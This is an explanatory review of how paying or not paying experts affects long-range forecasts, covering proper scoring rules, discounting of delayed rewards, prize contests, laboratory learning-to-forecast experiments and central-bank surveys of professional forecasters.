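# Incentivised and unincentivised elicitation of long-range forecasts from experts

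## What it means to pay for a forecast, and why distance makes it harder

Forecast elicitation means getting people to state what they expect to happen, in a form that others can use and later check. The answer may be a probability (a 30% chance of a recession next year), a quantity such as the inflation rate, or a date. Central banks poll economists, governments have funded forecasting tournaments on geopolitics, and in recent years researchers have asked many specialists when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach various milestones. Some of these forecasters earn more if they turn out to be right, but many do not.

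The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it is about. A forecast is resolved when a stated criterion settles the question. A forecast of next quarter's unemployment rate has a horizon of a few months, and a statistics agency resolves it by publishing the rate. A forecast of the year in which machines will be able to do most paid work may have a horizon of decades, and reasonable people could still disagree then about whether machines had reached that point.

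### Kinds of reward

An organiser can offer a forecaster nothing and rely on interest or goodwill, pay a flat fee for the forecaster's time regardless of accuracy, or offer accuracy pay, which depends on how close the forecast comes to the outcome. Reputation is another reward, which costs the organiser little and is often combined with the others. The Good Judgment Project, a large geopolitical tournament, gave the top 2% of its forecasters the title of "superforecaster"; Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) mention in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that the title also brought free travel to a conference. Reputation or a score can motivate forecasters at least as strongly as money. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, describe people who spend long and mostly unpaid hours on public forecasting sites because they care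 about their score. So when a study compares forecasters with and without accuracy pay, those without it usually have some other motive.

A reward might improve a forecast by making the forecaster work harder, such as by reading more, building a model, or revising a first guess. It might also make the forecaster more honest, which matters when someone has a reason to misstate their beliefs, such as wanting to please an employer or look bold. Or it might change who answers. These effects can conflict, since a large prize may attract many forecasters and then tempt them to gamble.

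### Scoring a stated belief

Theory helps most with getting forecasters to report honestly. A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters expect the best score by reporting what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if they expect any other report to score worse. Meteorologists developed the first of these rules in the 1950s. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the mathematics, notes that economists have long recognised that the rules can elicit opinions. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) reports a broad consensus across disciplines that scores for probabilities should be proper.

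The Brier score is the usual example. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. Take someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 0.7, she expects a loss of

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

If she reports 0.9, to sound surer than she is, she expects

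0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

A person who believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r* expects a loss of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and her report cannot reduce it. The second is the extra loss from misreporting, which is zero only when *r* equals *p*.

Many sensible-looking formulas lack this property. If the organiser scores the plain gap instead of the squared gap, the same forecaster expects to lose 0.42 by honestly reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by claiming certainty. For quantities and dates, Witkowski and colleagues point out that a squared penalty gives the forecaster reason to report the mean of her beliefs, while a plain-gap penalty gives her reason to report the median.

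A strictly proper rule also gives forecasters some reason to work. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) states the general result that if two forecasters both make the best use of what they know, the one with extra information expects the better score.

A forecaster who dislikes risk may not behave as the formula assumes, because she can narrow the gap between her good and bad payments by reporting closer to 50%. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* describes a fix in which the forecaster's error determines her chance of winning a fixed prize, so that her attitude to risk no longer affects which report is best for her. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this fix and found that information about the incentives made people's reports less truthful and pulled them systematically towards the centre, even though the rule is proper in theory.

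A proper scoring rule also doesn't determine which questions a forecaster will answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.16 who wants to protect that average should answer only questions where the event's probability is below 20% or above 80%. She should skip the rest even if she knows their exact probabilities. Questions about the distant future often fall in the range she would skip.

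### What delay does to the reward

Suppose an organiser pays $100 × (1 − Brier score). A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects $79 if she reports 70% and $75 if she reports 90%, so she expects to earn $4 more by reporting honestly. If the payment comes in 15 years and she discounts the future at 5% a year, that $4 is worth about $1.92 to her today ($4 ÷ 1.05¹⁵).

| Report, when the belief is 70% | Expected Brier score | Expected pay | Cost of misreporting | The same cost today, with pay in 15 years |
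|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | $75.00 | $4.00 | $1.92 |
| 70% | 0.21 | $79.00 | none | none |
| 75% | 0.2125 | $78.75 | $0.25 | $0.12 |
| 90% | 0.25 | $75.00 | $4.00 | $1.92 |
| 100% | 0.30 | $70.00 | $9.00 | $4.33 |

A forecaster who exaggerates slightly loses almost no money, because the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the probability she states and the one she believes. The 50% row shows the reward for effort. If she would say 50% offhand but could reach a well-founded 70% or 30% with an afternoon's reading, the reading gains her $4 when the organiser pays at once. With a 15-year wait it gains her $1.92, which is unlikely to persuade a specialist to do much reading.

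An organiser can offset discounting by investing the prize money. Setting $100 aside today at 5% a year lets the organiser promise about $208, which brings the value of honesty back to $4. But many people discount future money at more than 5% a year. For a forecaster who discounts at 20%, honesty is worth 26 cents under the original promise and 54 cents under the larger one. A forecaster may also doubt that the organiser will last. If she sees a 2% chance each year that the organiser closes or abandons the project, the $1.92 falls to $1.42. Similar discounting affects the prices of long-dated contracts in prediction markets.

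If the payment date is fixed, delay weakens the incentive to be honest but doesn't change the best report, which is still 70%. The best report does change when the date depends on the answer. A question such as "Will this happen by 2041?" can resolve yes early, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is 30% and expects her money after 5 years if the answer is yes and after 15 if it is no. At a 5% discount rate, the earlier payment counts for more, so her best report under the same payment formula rises to 41%. The organiser can prevent this by paying everyone on the final date.

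Forecasters do notice when the timing of a question's resolution affects their reward. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked user of the platform CSET-Foretell, who commented on a question about antitrust suits that a yes would earn him many points, whereas a no would probably take five years, by which time he would not care. They also found a timing flaw in the scoring formula of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The formula gave full weight to forecasts on questions that closed early. If an event had a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question would otherwise run for a year and resolve as no, the opening forecast with the best expected score was 74%.

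Some distant questions never resolve. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasts. One, from 1964, was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Because the internet grew steadily, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. One from 1967 was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but two sources for the actual number disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15. In many exercises Muehlhauser found no concrete plan to check the forecasts, and he asks how strong an incentive for accuracy could be without one.

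Forecasts of dates are also harder to score because the event may not have happened by the time scoring is due. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* covers scoring in that situation. Still, if two people agree about every year up to 2041 but disagree sharply about later years, nothing observed by 2041 can show whose forecast is better.

Feedback on long-range forecasts also comes late. A weather forecaster can check today's forecast tomorrow and adjust. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed judgments from 1988 and 1997 that reached up to 25 years ahead. After waiting that long for a result, a forecaster has little time left in their career to learn from it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) adds that good short-term stand-ins for long-run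 outcomes are hard to find. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring*, is one way to avoid the wait. It rewards forecasters for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group.

### One prize for the best forecaster

Organisers rarely pay every forecaster by score, even when the outcome is near. Witkowski and colleagues explain that a single large prize attracts attention, as Netflix's $1,000,000 contest for predicting film ratings did, and that one payment is cheaper to administer than hundreds. But a forecaster who wants to come first has a different aim from one who wants a low expected Brier score.

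In the simplest example, two people compete for a prize by forecasting one event. One believes it has an 80% chance of happening; the other believes 90% and reports it. If the first honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead would raise her estimated chance of winning to 80%, because she would then win if the event happens.

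Forecasters can use the same manoeuvre when they predict dates. In another of their examples, three forecasters agree that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. If the range is the next 20 years and all three name the midpoint, each has a one-in-three chance of winning. If one of them instead names a slightly earlier date, she raises her chance to nearly one half without changing her own view of when the event will happen, because she wins in almost every case where it comes in the first ten years.

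Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that forecasters who care about beating a rival should typically report probabilities closer to zero or one than their true beliefs. Readers who take the reports at face value may think well-calibrated forecasters are overconfident, although someone who knows about the contest can correct for the exaggeration. Andrew Landgraf used this logic in a 2017 competition to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for data science contests. After winning, he explained that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the submission most likely to win a prize.

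Adding questions to a contest can weaken the incentive to misreport, but does not always remove it. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the probabilities in a five-question contest against 30 others, with prizes for the top three. Honest reports placed her in the top three 13.46% of the time. Distorting one question raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. After about ten questions, the gain from distorting any one of them was much smaller. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) models a contest in which one contestant knows the true odds and the rest know nothing. Even with 32 or more outcomes to forecast, if she knows that each has a 90% chance, she does better to report 70%, because moderate reports make her score less variable and protect her lead. Weaker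 contestants exaggerate because they need a more variable score to have a chance of winning. The paper also finds near-honest reporting between two contestants when each is sufficiently unsure of the other's quality and of the outcomes, which is perhaps closer to real contests with few questions.

Long-range contests usually have few questions that resolve in the time people are willing to wait, and a single prize discourages honest forecasts most when there are few questions. A lottery can restore the incentive to be honest. Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty can be strictly the best strategy in every case only if chance plays a part in choosing the winner. They propose a draw in which each of *n* entrants starts with a 1/*n* chance of winning, which is then adjusted up or down by how far her score is above or below the average of the others' scores. In the two-person example above,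 an honest 80% gives the first forecaster a 50.5% chance of the prize and a bold 95% gives her 49.4%. The advantage of honesty is only 1.1 percentage points, and in a field of 100 nobody's chance on a single question can exceed 2%. Sempere and Lawsen worry that such flat odds leave entrants with little reason to work. They add that a lottery does nothing about people who want the top rank for its own sake.

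How much any of this affects actual experts is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from economics and from short horizons. We need to know what paying for accuracy changes, whether through effort, honesty or who takes part, and which methods suit estimates of events decades away. We also need to know how much of the evidence applies to AI timelines, where some forecasters are developers (companies that build the most advanced AI models, and their staff) and others are outside experts who don't work for those companies.

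## Learning-to-forecast experiments: paid forecasts in a laboratory economy

Economists can pay forecasters for accuracy within the hour by creating a small economy in a laboratory. In a learning-to-forecast experiment, volunteers at computers repeatedly forecast a price or an inflation rate, and a program calculates the actual figure from an economic model that takes their forecasts as an input. Ramon Marimon and colleagues introduced the design in 1993. The researcher knows what each forecaster had seen, how much each stood to gain from being right, and what the price would have been if everyone had forecast rationally. Surveys can't offer that much control, but laboratory forecasts may not resemble survey forecasts.

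The main drawback of these experiments is their unrealistic timescale. A "long horizon" is a number of periods within one session, often about ten, and participants are paid the same day.

### One session, step by step

Colasante, Alfarano and Camacho-Cuena (2018) ran a fairly standard version at the Universitat Jaume I in Castellón, Spain, for *The term structure of cross-sectional dispersion of expectations in a Learning-to-Forecast Experiment*. Six people formed a market and played professional forecasters for 20 periods. They forecast the price of an asset that paid an average dividend of 3.25 a period (3.5 in some sessions), in an economy with a 5% interest rate. Each participant could see the average dividend, the interest rate, every past price, her own earlier forecasts and her earnings so far. The instructions explained only in words whether higher forecasts would push the price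 up or down.

A rational investor would value this asset at the dividend divided by the interest rate, 3.25 ÷ 0.05 = 65. Economists call this the fundamental price. At the start of each period every participant entered a forecast of the price at the end of it. The program averaged the six forecasts and computed

price = 65 + (average forecast − 65) ÷ 1.05 + a small random shock.

If the forecasts average 80, the price without the shock is 65 + 15 ÷ 1.05 = 79.3. Participants then saw the price and their points, and moved on to the next period. A second version of the experiment subtracted the middle term instead of adding it, so the same average forecast gives 65 − 15 ÷ 1.05 = 50.7.

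A forecast that missed by *f* earned 250 ÷ (1 + (*f*/2)²) points. A perfect forecast earned 250, a miss of 2 earned 125 and a miss of 6 earned 25. The 90 participants, in 15 markets, earned an average of about 20 euros each for roughly 50 minutes' work.

### What the points reward

A typical payoff in these experiments is simpler still: 100 ÷ (1 + *f*) points, where *f* is the absolute error. It looks like a sensible reward for accuracy, but it is not a proper scoring rule for the mean. Take someone who believes that inflation will be either 2%, with a chance of 0.6, or 8%, with a chance of 0.4. Her mean forecast is 4.4%. If she reports 2, she expects

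0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 ÷ (1 + 6) = 60 + 5.7 ≈ 66 points.

If she reports 4.4, she misses by 2.4 or by 3.6, and expects

0.6 × 100 ÷ 3.4 + 0.4 × 100 ÷ 4.6 = 17.6 + 8.7 ≈ 26 points.

The reward falls steeply near zero error. A forecaster loses half the points if she misses by one percentage point, but only about two more points if she misses by six instead of five, so she does best to bet on hitting one value exactly.

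The formula doesn't reliably elicit the median either, although it uses the absolute error. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.4 to 2%, 0.25 to 4% and 0.35 to 8%. Her median is 4%, but she expects about 53 points from reporting 2% and 45 from reporting 4%.

If a participant's beliefs form a single symmetrical hump, the mean, the median and the most likely value coincide, so it doesn't matter which one she reports. But if her beliefs are lopsided or have two peaks, a researcher who reads her answer as a mean will misinterpret it, even if she is doing her best to earn money.

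The formula from Castellón squares the error, but that alone does not solve the problem. The table gives the expected points for the person torn between 2 and 8 under that formula, the simpler one, and a third that subtracts the squared error from a fixed maximum.

| Payoff for an error of *f* | Report 2 | Report 4.4 (the mean) | Report 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ (1 + *f*) | 66 | 26 | 49 |
| 250 ÷ (1 + (*f*/2)²) | 160 | 85 | 115 |
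| 1,100 − (1,100/49) × *f*² | 777 | 906 | 615 |

Only the last formula pays a participant most for reporting her mean. Evans, Hommes and colleagues (2022), in *Are long-horizon expectations (de-)stabilizing?*, used it in an experiment on forecast horizons, but they gave zero points for any error of 7 or more because negative points would be awkward to collect. With this floor, reporting the mean can again earn less than reporting another price when prices swing widely. A participant who sees a 0.6 chance that the price will be 50 and a 0.4 chance that it will be 80 earns nothing by reporting her mean of 62, because she will miss by 12 or 18. She can expect 660 points if she reports 50.

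### When forecasts move the outcome

Unlike weather forecasters, participants in these experiments affect what they are trying to predict, because the price depends on their average forecast. Suppose one participant in the Castellón market works out that the asset is worth 65, while the other five forecast 80. If she enters 65, the average forecast is 77.5 and the price is 76.9, so she misses by almost 12 and earns about 7 points out of 250. She would earn the most by forecasting about 79.2, because the price would then also be about 79.2.

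So a participant earns money by predicting the other participants' forecasts, and knowing what the asset is worth barely helps her. If all six forecast 80, each earns about 222 points even though the price is 14 above the fundamental, so they can learn almost nothing from their pay about the mispricing. If they then keep forecasting the last price, the gap shrinks by less than 5% a period and takes about 14 periods to halve.

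Economists call this positive feedback and regard it as a fair description of financial markets, where optimism raises prices. Negative feedback is more like farming, where growers who expect a high price plant more, which lowers the price. In the negative version of the experiment, a participant who expects the other five to forecast 80 should forecast about 54.7. Each participant has a reason to forecast a low price when the others forecast a high one, and vice versa. The only forecast that would be correct if all six made it is 65.

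Earlier experiments by Peter Heemeijer and colleagues, whose price equations Colasante and colleagues borrowed, had shown how much the type of feedback matters. With positive feedback, participants agreed with one another within a few periods, but the price took far longer to approach the fundamental. With negative feedback, the price reached the fundamental quickly, and participants took slightly longer to agree. Colasante and colleagues found the same contrast, with rational expectations describing only the negative-feedback markets well. Participants in both kinds of market were paid for accuracy by the same formula.

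### Ten periods ahead instead of one

Keynes argued in 1936 that a market preoccupied with short-term speculation would be unstable. But in work Evans published in 2019, long-horizon decisions made a standard model of the business cycle less stable. For asset prices, Evans and colleagues derived the prediction that longer horizons would increase stability, then tested it on 240 people at the University of Amsterdam in late 2016.

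Participants played farmers in a market for chickens. Each chicken laid a fixed number of eggs every period, which farmers could eat or trade for more chickens but could not store. In each period after the first, there was a 5% chance that avian flu would kill all the chickens. The fundamental price was 19 times the number of eggs a chicken laid per period, so a chicken that laid two eggs was worth 38 eggs. The market was based on a textbook model by Robert Lucas that is usually explained with trees and fruit. The researchers used chickens partly so that economics students would be less likely to recognise the model. They did not announce the fundamental price, and they changed the number of eggs with each new market so that participants could not reuse an earlier answer.

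Participants only made forecasts. A program traded for them, buying chickens for those who forecast higher prices than the rest and selling for those who forecast lower ones, and set the price at which demand matched supply. Short-horizon forecasters predicted the next period's price, while long-horizon forecasters predicted the average price over the next ten periods. In the model, a farmer's demand depends on her price forecasts only through that average, so long-horizon forecasters needed to give only one number.

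The horizon changes how strongly forecasts feed back into the price, and therefore how much a shared error reduces forecasters' earnings. If every participant forecasts the next period's price, an average forecast that is 20 too high makes the current price 19 too high, a feedback of 0.95. If everyone forecasts ten periods ahead, the same error raises the price by only about 15, a feedback of 0.746. If the chicken is worth 38 and everyone keeps forecasting 58, the short-horizon price settles at 57, so each forecast is off by 1 and earns 1,078 of a possible 1,100 points. The long-horizon price settles at about 52.9, so each forecast is off by about 5 and earns roughly 520 points.

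#### How the chicken farmers earned their money

Each market had ten participants and ran in blocks of 20 periods. Participants learned only at the end of a block whether and when the flu had struck. At the end of a market, a random draw with equal odds decided whether they were paid for their forecasting points or their "consumption" points, which depended on how many eggs they had eaten. Evans and colleagues converted 2,000 points into one euro, so a perfect forecast was worth 55 cents and one that was off by 5 was worth 27 cents. Participants earned 22.90 euros on average, with a range from 10.80 to 36.60.

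Even this short horizon complicated payment. The researchers could not score a participant's first forecast until period 11, and no forecast counted if the chickens died before its ten periods were over. To make up for the missing scores, they paid the last scorable forecast eleven times. In the example they gave participants, the chickens die in period 15, so the forecasts from periods 1 to 4 count once each, the forecast from period 5 counts eleven times, and later forecasts don't count. Participants didn't know which forecast would be the last scorable one, so they had a reason to take care over all of them. If the chickens died before period 11, which by the stated odds happens in about 37% of markets, there was no forecasting score and participants received their consumption points.

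The wait was still very short compared with real long-range forecasting. Participants made about 76 forecasts each in sessions that mostly ended within two hours, so ten periods lasted about 15 minutes. They had no need to discount their earnings for the delay or doubt that they would be paid, and a computer resolved every question exactly.

#### What happened to prices

The team ran four kinds of market, with six groups of participants in each. For every market, they estimated the level the price was heading towards. They then checked whether this level was closer to the fundamental value than the starting price was, and whether they could distinguish it from the fundamental value.

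| Forecasters in each market | Feedback | Markets | Price moved closer to the fundamental | Final price indistinguishable from the fundamental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 short-horizon | 0.95 | 18 | fewer than half | 2 |
| 7 short, 3 long | 0.86 | 18 | fewer than two-thirds | 2 |
| 5 short, 5 long | 0.82 | 13 | most | 3 |
| 10 long-horizon | 0.75 | 14 | all but one | 4 |

In markets with only short-horizon forecasters, prices strayed far from the fundamental value for long periods. In some markets they settled above or below it, and in others they went through bubbles and crashes. In one market, a participant's forecasts reached the software's limit of 1,000 eggs for a chicken worth 76. The average gap between the price and the fundamental value, as a share of the fundamental value, was 56 percentage points larger than in markets with only long-horizon forecasters.

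Three long-horizon forecasters out of ten removed about four-fifths of that difference, and five removed all of it. The authors therefore conclude that even a modest share of long-horizon forecasters steadies the market. This conclusion holds better for the size of price swings than for where prices end up. By the authors' test, more than a third of markets with three long-horizon forecasters did not move closer to the fundamental. Even with five long-horizon forecasters, two markets played by the same group had estimated final prices more than 90% above the fundamental. Each mix was tested with six independent groups, so one unusual group can noticeably shift its results.

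Evans and colleagues also looked at how individuals forecast. More than half of the short-horizon forecasters behaved like trend-chasers, starting from the last price and expecting part of the latest change to continue. More than a third of the long-horizon forecasters behaved as if they were moving their previous forecast part of the way towards the latest price, which damps a bubble instead of feeding it. The same split appeared in the mixed markets, where both kinds of forecaster watched the same prices, so the weaker feedback can't be the whole explanation, and asking about a longer period also changed how people forecast.

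Forecasting over a longer horizon also made participants disagree more. In the evenly split markets, the typical spread of forecasts was about 6% of the average forecast among short-horizon participants and 16% among long-horizon ones. In this setting the disagreement was useful, because people who disagree are less likely to follow a false trend together. Judging the two groups by how closely their members agreed would have favoured the short-horizon group, which was inflating the bubble.

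Practice didn't help much. Groups played up to five markets in a row, and bubbles sometimes appeared only in the later ones. Starting prices also tended to follow the prices of the previous market, even though the chickens in the new market laid a different number of eggs and were worth a different amount.

Participants' forecasting points, as a share of the maximum, also did not differ significantly between the four kinds of market. According to the paper, when feedback is close to one, forecast errors can be small even if the price is far from the asset's fundamental value. The experiment therefore shows that people can earn a normal reward for accuracy in a badly mispriced market. It cannot show what a flat fee would have done, because every participant was paid for accuracy.

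Some forecasts probably did not reflect participants' honest beliefs. In the final questionnaire, a few participants reported deliberately entering low forecasts. Some wanted to bring down a bubble that was hurting their egg consumption, and others wanted the program to sell their chickens while the price was high. Drawing one of the two payoffs at random prevents participants from hedging between them, but it can't stop them from giving up a few forecasting points to improve their trades.

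### Asking the same people about both horizons

In Castellón, Colasante and colleagues asked each participant for both short-run and long-run forecasts, whereas each participant in Amsterdam forecast at only one horizon. At the start of every period, the Castellón participants forecast the price for that period and for each remaining period, for a total of 20 short-run and 190 long-run forecasts per person. Only the short-run forecasts entered the price equation.

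The long-run forecasts had their own pay scale, with 25 points for a forecast within 5 of the eventual price, 12 points for one within 10, and 5 points for one within 15. The researchers chose steps because they feared a smooth formula would make the task look too hard to be worth the effort. They set the levels so that a participant could earn about as much in total from long-run forecasts as from short-run ones. Each long-run forecast was therefore worth at most a tenth of a short-run one. Improving a forecast that was already within 5 of the right price earned nothing more. The incentive is blunt, but perhaps sensible for a question that most people can answer only roughly.

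Asking for the extra forecasts did not change how prices moved or how people made their short-run forecasts. In an earlier experiment by the same group, Colasante, Alfarano and colleagues found that people start from an anchor and adjust, and that their long-run forecasts vary more than their short-run ones (*Long-run expectations in a learning-to-forecast experiment*, 2018). In the 2016 working paper behind that article, they also reported that people were slower to revise their long-run forecasts.

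In the later experiment, how disagreement grew with the horizon depended on the feedback. With negative feedback, disagreement levelled off at longer horizons. Participants were learning that the price would return to 65, so a forecast for period 20 was not much harder than one for period 12. With positive feedback, disagreement grew faster and faster as the horizon lengthened.

Simple trend-following would produce that second pattern. Suppose the price has just risen by 2 to reach 70. One participant expects it to keep rising by half that amount, or 1, each period, and another expects one and a half times that amount, or 3. They forecast 71 and 73 for the current period, and 80 and 100 for nine periods later. The gap between their forecasts is ten times as large at the longer horizon, and the variance is a hundred times as large, although each participant assumes a constant rise per period.

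These two people would have seen the same prices and faced the same pay scale, so private information can't explain the gap. They differ only in how far they expect a trend to continue. Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann reached a similar view from survey data in 2010, when they attributed long-run disagreement among macroeconomic forecasters to different starting beliefs or models.

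## Surveys of professional forecasters: no accuracy pay, but other motives

Some of the longest records of economic forecasting come from surveys that pay nothing for accuracy. Central banks run them because expected inflation can affect actual inflation by influencing decisions about wages, prices and saving. Unlike the volunteers in laboratory markets, the respondents forecast for a living, and they usually have a forecast ready before the questionnaire arrives.

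### Two long-running panels

Two American research bodies started the US Survey of Professional Forecasters in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the bank sends each quarter's questionnaire on the day the government first estimates the previous quarter's output. Panellists have about ten days to reply, and the results appear about three days after the deadline. The panel is small, with 32 forecasters contributing to the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026). Recent participants work at banks, universities, consultancies and, in one case, a plastics industry trade association.

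The European Central Bank (ECB) has run a similar survey since 1999, the year the euro began. In *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues report an average of 58 replies per quarterly round. The ECB looks for people with a forecasting job, knowledge of the euro area, and several years' experience or an international reputation. They must also produce their own forecasts. Some institutions left the panel after joining forecasting networks, because they no longer had independent forecasts to give.

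Both surveys ask for point forecasts and probabilities. The American panellists, for example, divide their probability for a year's economic growth among 11 ranges and state the chance that output will shrink in a given quarter. For the third quarter of 2026, the average answer to the latter was 13.3%, down from 25.1% three months earlier.

The ECB doesn't tell respondents whether a point forecast should be the mean, the median or the most likely value. Suppose someone gives inflation a 70% chance of being 2%, a 10% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 4%. Her median and most likely value are both 2%, but her mean is 2.3%. A growing share of respondents say they report the median or the most likely value, so a panel can be worried about high inflation without its point forecasts reflecting that.

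The ECB survey's longest horizon is four or five calendar years, depending on the quarter. The American survey asks for average inflation over ten years and, once a year, for ten-year averages of growth, productivity, and the returns on shares and government debt (Philadelphia Fed, *Documentation*, 2021). The ten-year inflation forecasts made in 2026 cover 2026 to 2035, so nobody can fully check them until 2036.

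The Philadelphia Fed describes its panellists as people who make projections as part of their jobs, and mentions no fee in its account of the survey. In each release, it thanks recent contributors by name and lists their employers, except for those who prefer to stay anonymous. It publishes individual forecasts under confidential ID numbers and never links them to names, so readers can work out which number has the best record but not whose it is. Taking part takes some effort, and a few ECB panellists have withdrawn because they were too busy.

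### Why professionals might not need accuracy pay

Michael Keane and David Runkle gave the standard defence of these surveys in 1990. They argued that professional forecasters already have a financial reason to be accurate, because they give the survey the same forecasts they sell. A bonus from the survey would add little incentive beyond the risk of losing clients.

Keane and Runkle also tested whether American price forecasts made good use of the available information. If a forecaster uses everything she knows, nothing she knew at the time should predict her error. Earlier studies had found predictable errors, but Keane and Runkle partly blamed the studies' methods. Some studies averaged the forecasts of people who had different information, or checked forecasts against data that the government had since revised. Others treated forecasters' errors as independent, although a surprise such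 as an oil shock makes everyone wrong at once. After correcting for these problems, they could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were rational.

Their evidence concerned short-horizon forecasts, which clients can check while they still remember who made them. Clients will usually decide whether to renew a subscription long before they can check a ten-year inflation forecast. The defence also assumes that clients pay for accuracy alone, but an employer may value a forecaster who gets press coverage, and a client may be unable to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one.

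### How reputation can distort a forecast

In 2006 Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed how a forecaster who wants to look well informed can end up too close to the consensus. Suppose the consensus for inflation is 2%, a forecaster's own model predicts 4%, and she trusts the two equally. Her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who expect honesty can work backwards from 3% to the model's 4%, and will later judge her by how close her model came to the outcome. She expects inflation of 3%, so she wants them to think her model predicted 3%. She therefore publishes 2.5%, which is what an honest forecaster would publish if her model predicted 3%.

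Clients may realise that a forecaster is shading her forecast and adjust for it, but she then has a new reason to shade it. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's equilibrium, clients are no longer misled, but the forecasts become vaguer. Clients might learn that a forecaster expects inflation above the consensus, but not how far above.

A desire for publicity has the opposite effect. In a 1999 model by David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, employers reward forecasters both for general accuracy and for the publicity they attract when they turn out to be the most accurate. For example, 12 forecasters might all believe that growth has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance of being 3%. Those who name the right figure share the publicity equally.

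If all 12 say 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting one twelfth of the publicity, and so can expect about 4% of it. Someone who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of getting all of it. Others will also switch, until three forecasters say 1%, six say 2% and three say 3%. Each can then expect about 8%, and nobody gains by switching again. The forecasts now differ, even though all 12 forecasters still agree on how likely each outcome is.

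Boldness makes a forecaster less accurate on average. In this example, saying 3% instead of 2% triples her expected squared error, from 0.5 to 1.5. Laster and colleagues therefore predicted that the forecasters with the most to gain from publicity would stray furthest from the consensus. They found this pattern in 20 years of growth forecasts, where independent forecasting firms tended to be bolder than banks or industrial companies.

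Readers who rely on a survey's average should worry more about herding than about publicity-seeking. The 12 publicity-seekers' forecasts still average 2%, which is what they all believe. But if every member of a panel withholds half of the information from her own model, the average loses that information too. Herding also makes the panel's members seem to agree more than they do.

A forecaster's incentives may change over a career. Owen Lamont (2002) studied the named forecasters in *Business Week*'s annual survey and found that their forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and better established. A young forecaster may lose her job if she makes an unusual forecast that turns out wrong, a risk that is smaller for an established one.

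#### Does anonymity help?

If forecasters distort their forecasts because they fear for their reputations, an anonymous survey should get more honest answers. In 1997, Tom Stark repeated Lamont's test on the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous panel, working from an earlier version of Lamont's paper, and did not find the same effect of experience. That result fits the reputation theory, but the two surveys also differ in who takes part and what they ask, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of anonymity.

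Keane and Runkle's defence raises a problem, because if professionals send the survey the same forecasts they sell, any distortion meant for clients will appear in the anonymous survey too. Ottaviani and Sørensen have noted that forecasters often seem to reuse their client forecasts in this way, since preparing a second set takes work and brings them no benefit.

In 2015, Michael Clements tested the anonymous American forecasts for strategic behaviour. If a forecaster honestly reports her median, the outcome should fall above it about half the time, whether her forecast is above or below the consensus. If she exaggerates her disagreements with the consensus, outcomes will tend to fall on the consensus side of her forecast. Clements found signs of exaggeration at most horizons and of herding at the shortest.

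Anonymous forecasters gain no fame from a bold answer, so when they give one, they may be putting too much faith in their own information, a mistake that anonymity would not correct. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues reached a similar view in 2020, when they found that individual forecasters tend to overreact to news, both in the Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey and in one that names its forecasters.

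### Two surveys that reward accuracy with recognition

Laster and colleagues took their data from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly American newsletter that prints each contributor's name or firm beside their forecasts. Each year one of its forecasters wins an award for accuracy, which brings prestige and useful advertising.

This is close to the single-prize contest described earlier, which gives entrants a reason to take risks. Laster and colleagues found that the consensus beat almost every individual forecaster, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it. The award can't be the whole reason, because a forecaster who is right when others are wrong gets publicity even without it. Later awards have been based on several years of results, which makes one lucky gamble less useful.

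The Central Bank of Brazil ranks the forecasters in its survey more often. Banks, investment firms and consultancies can update their forecasts on any working day, and the central bank regularly publishes the names of the five most accurate institutions for variables such as inflation and the exchange rate. It keeps individual forecasts confidential, so respondents can earn a reputation without exposing each forecast to public scrutiny.

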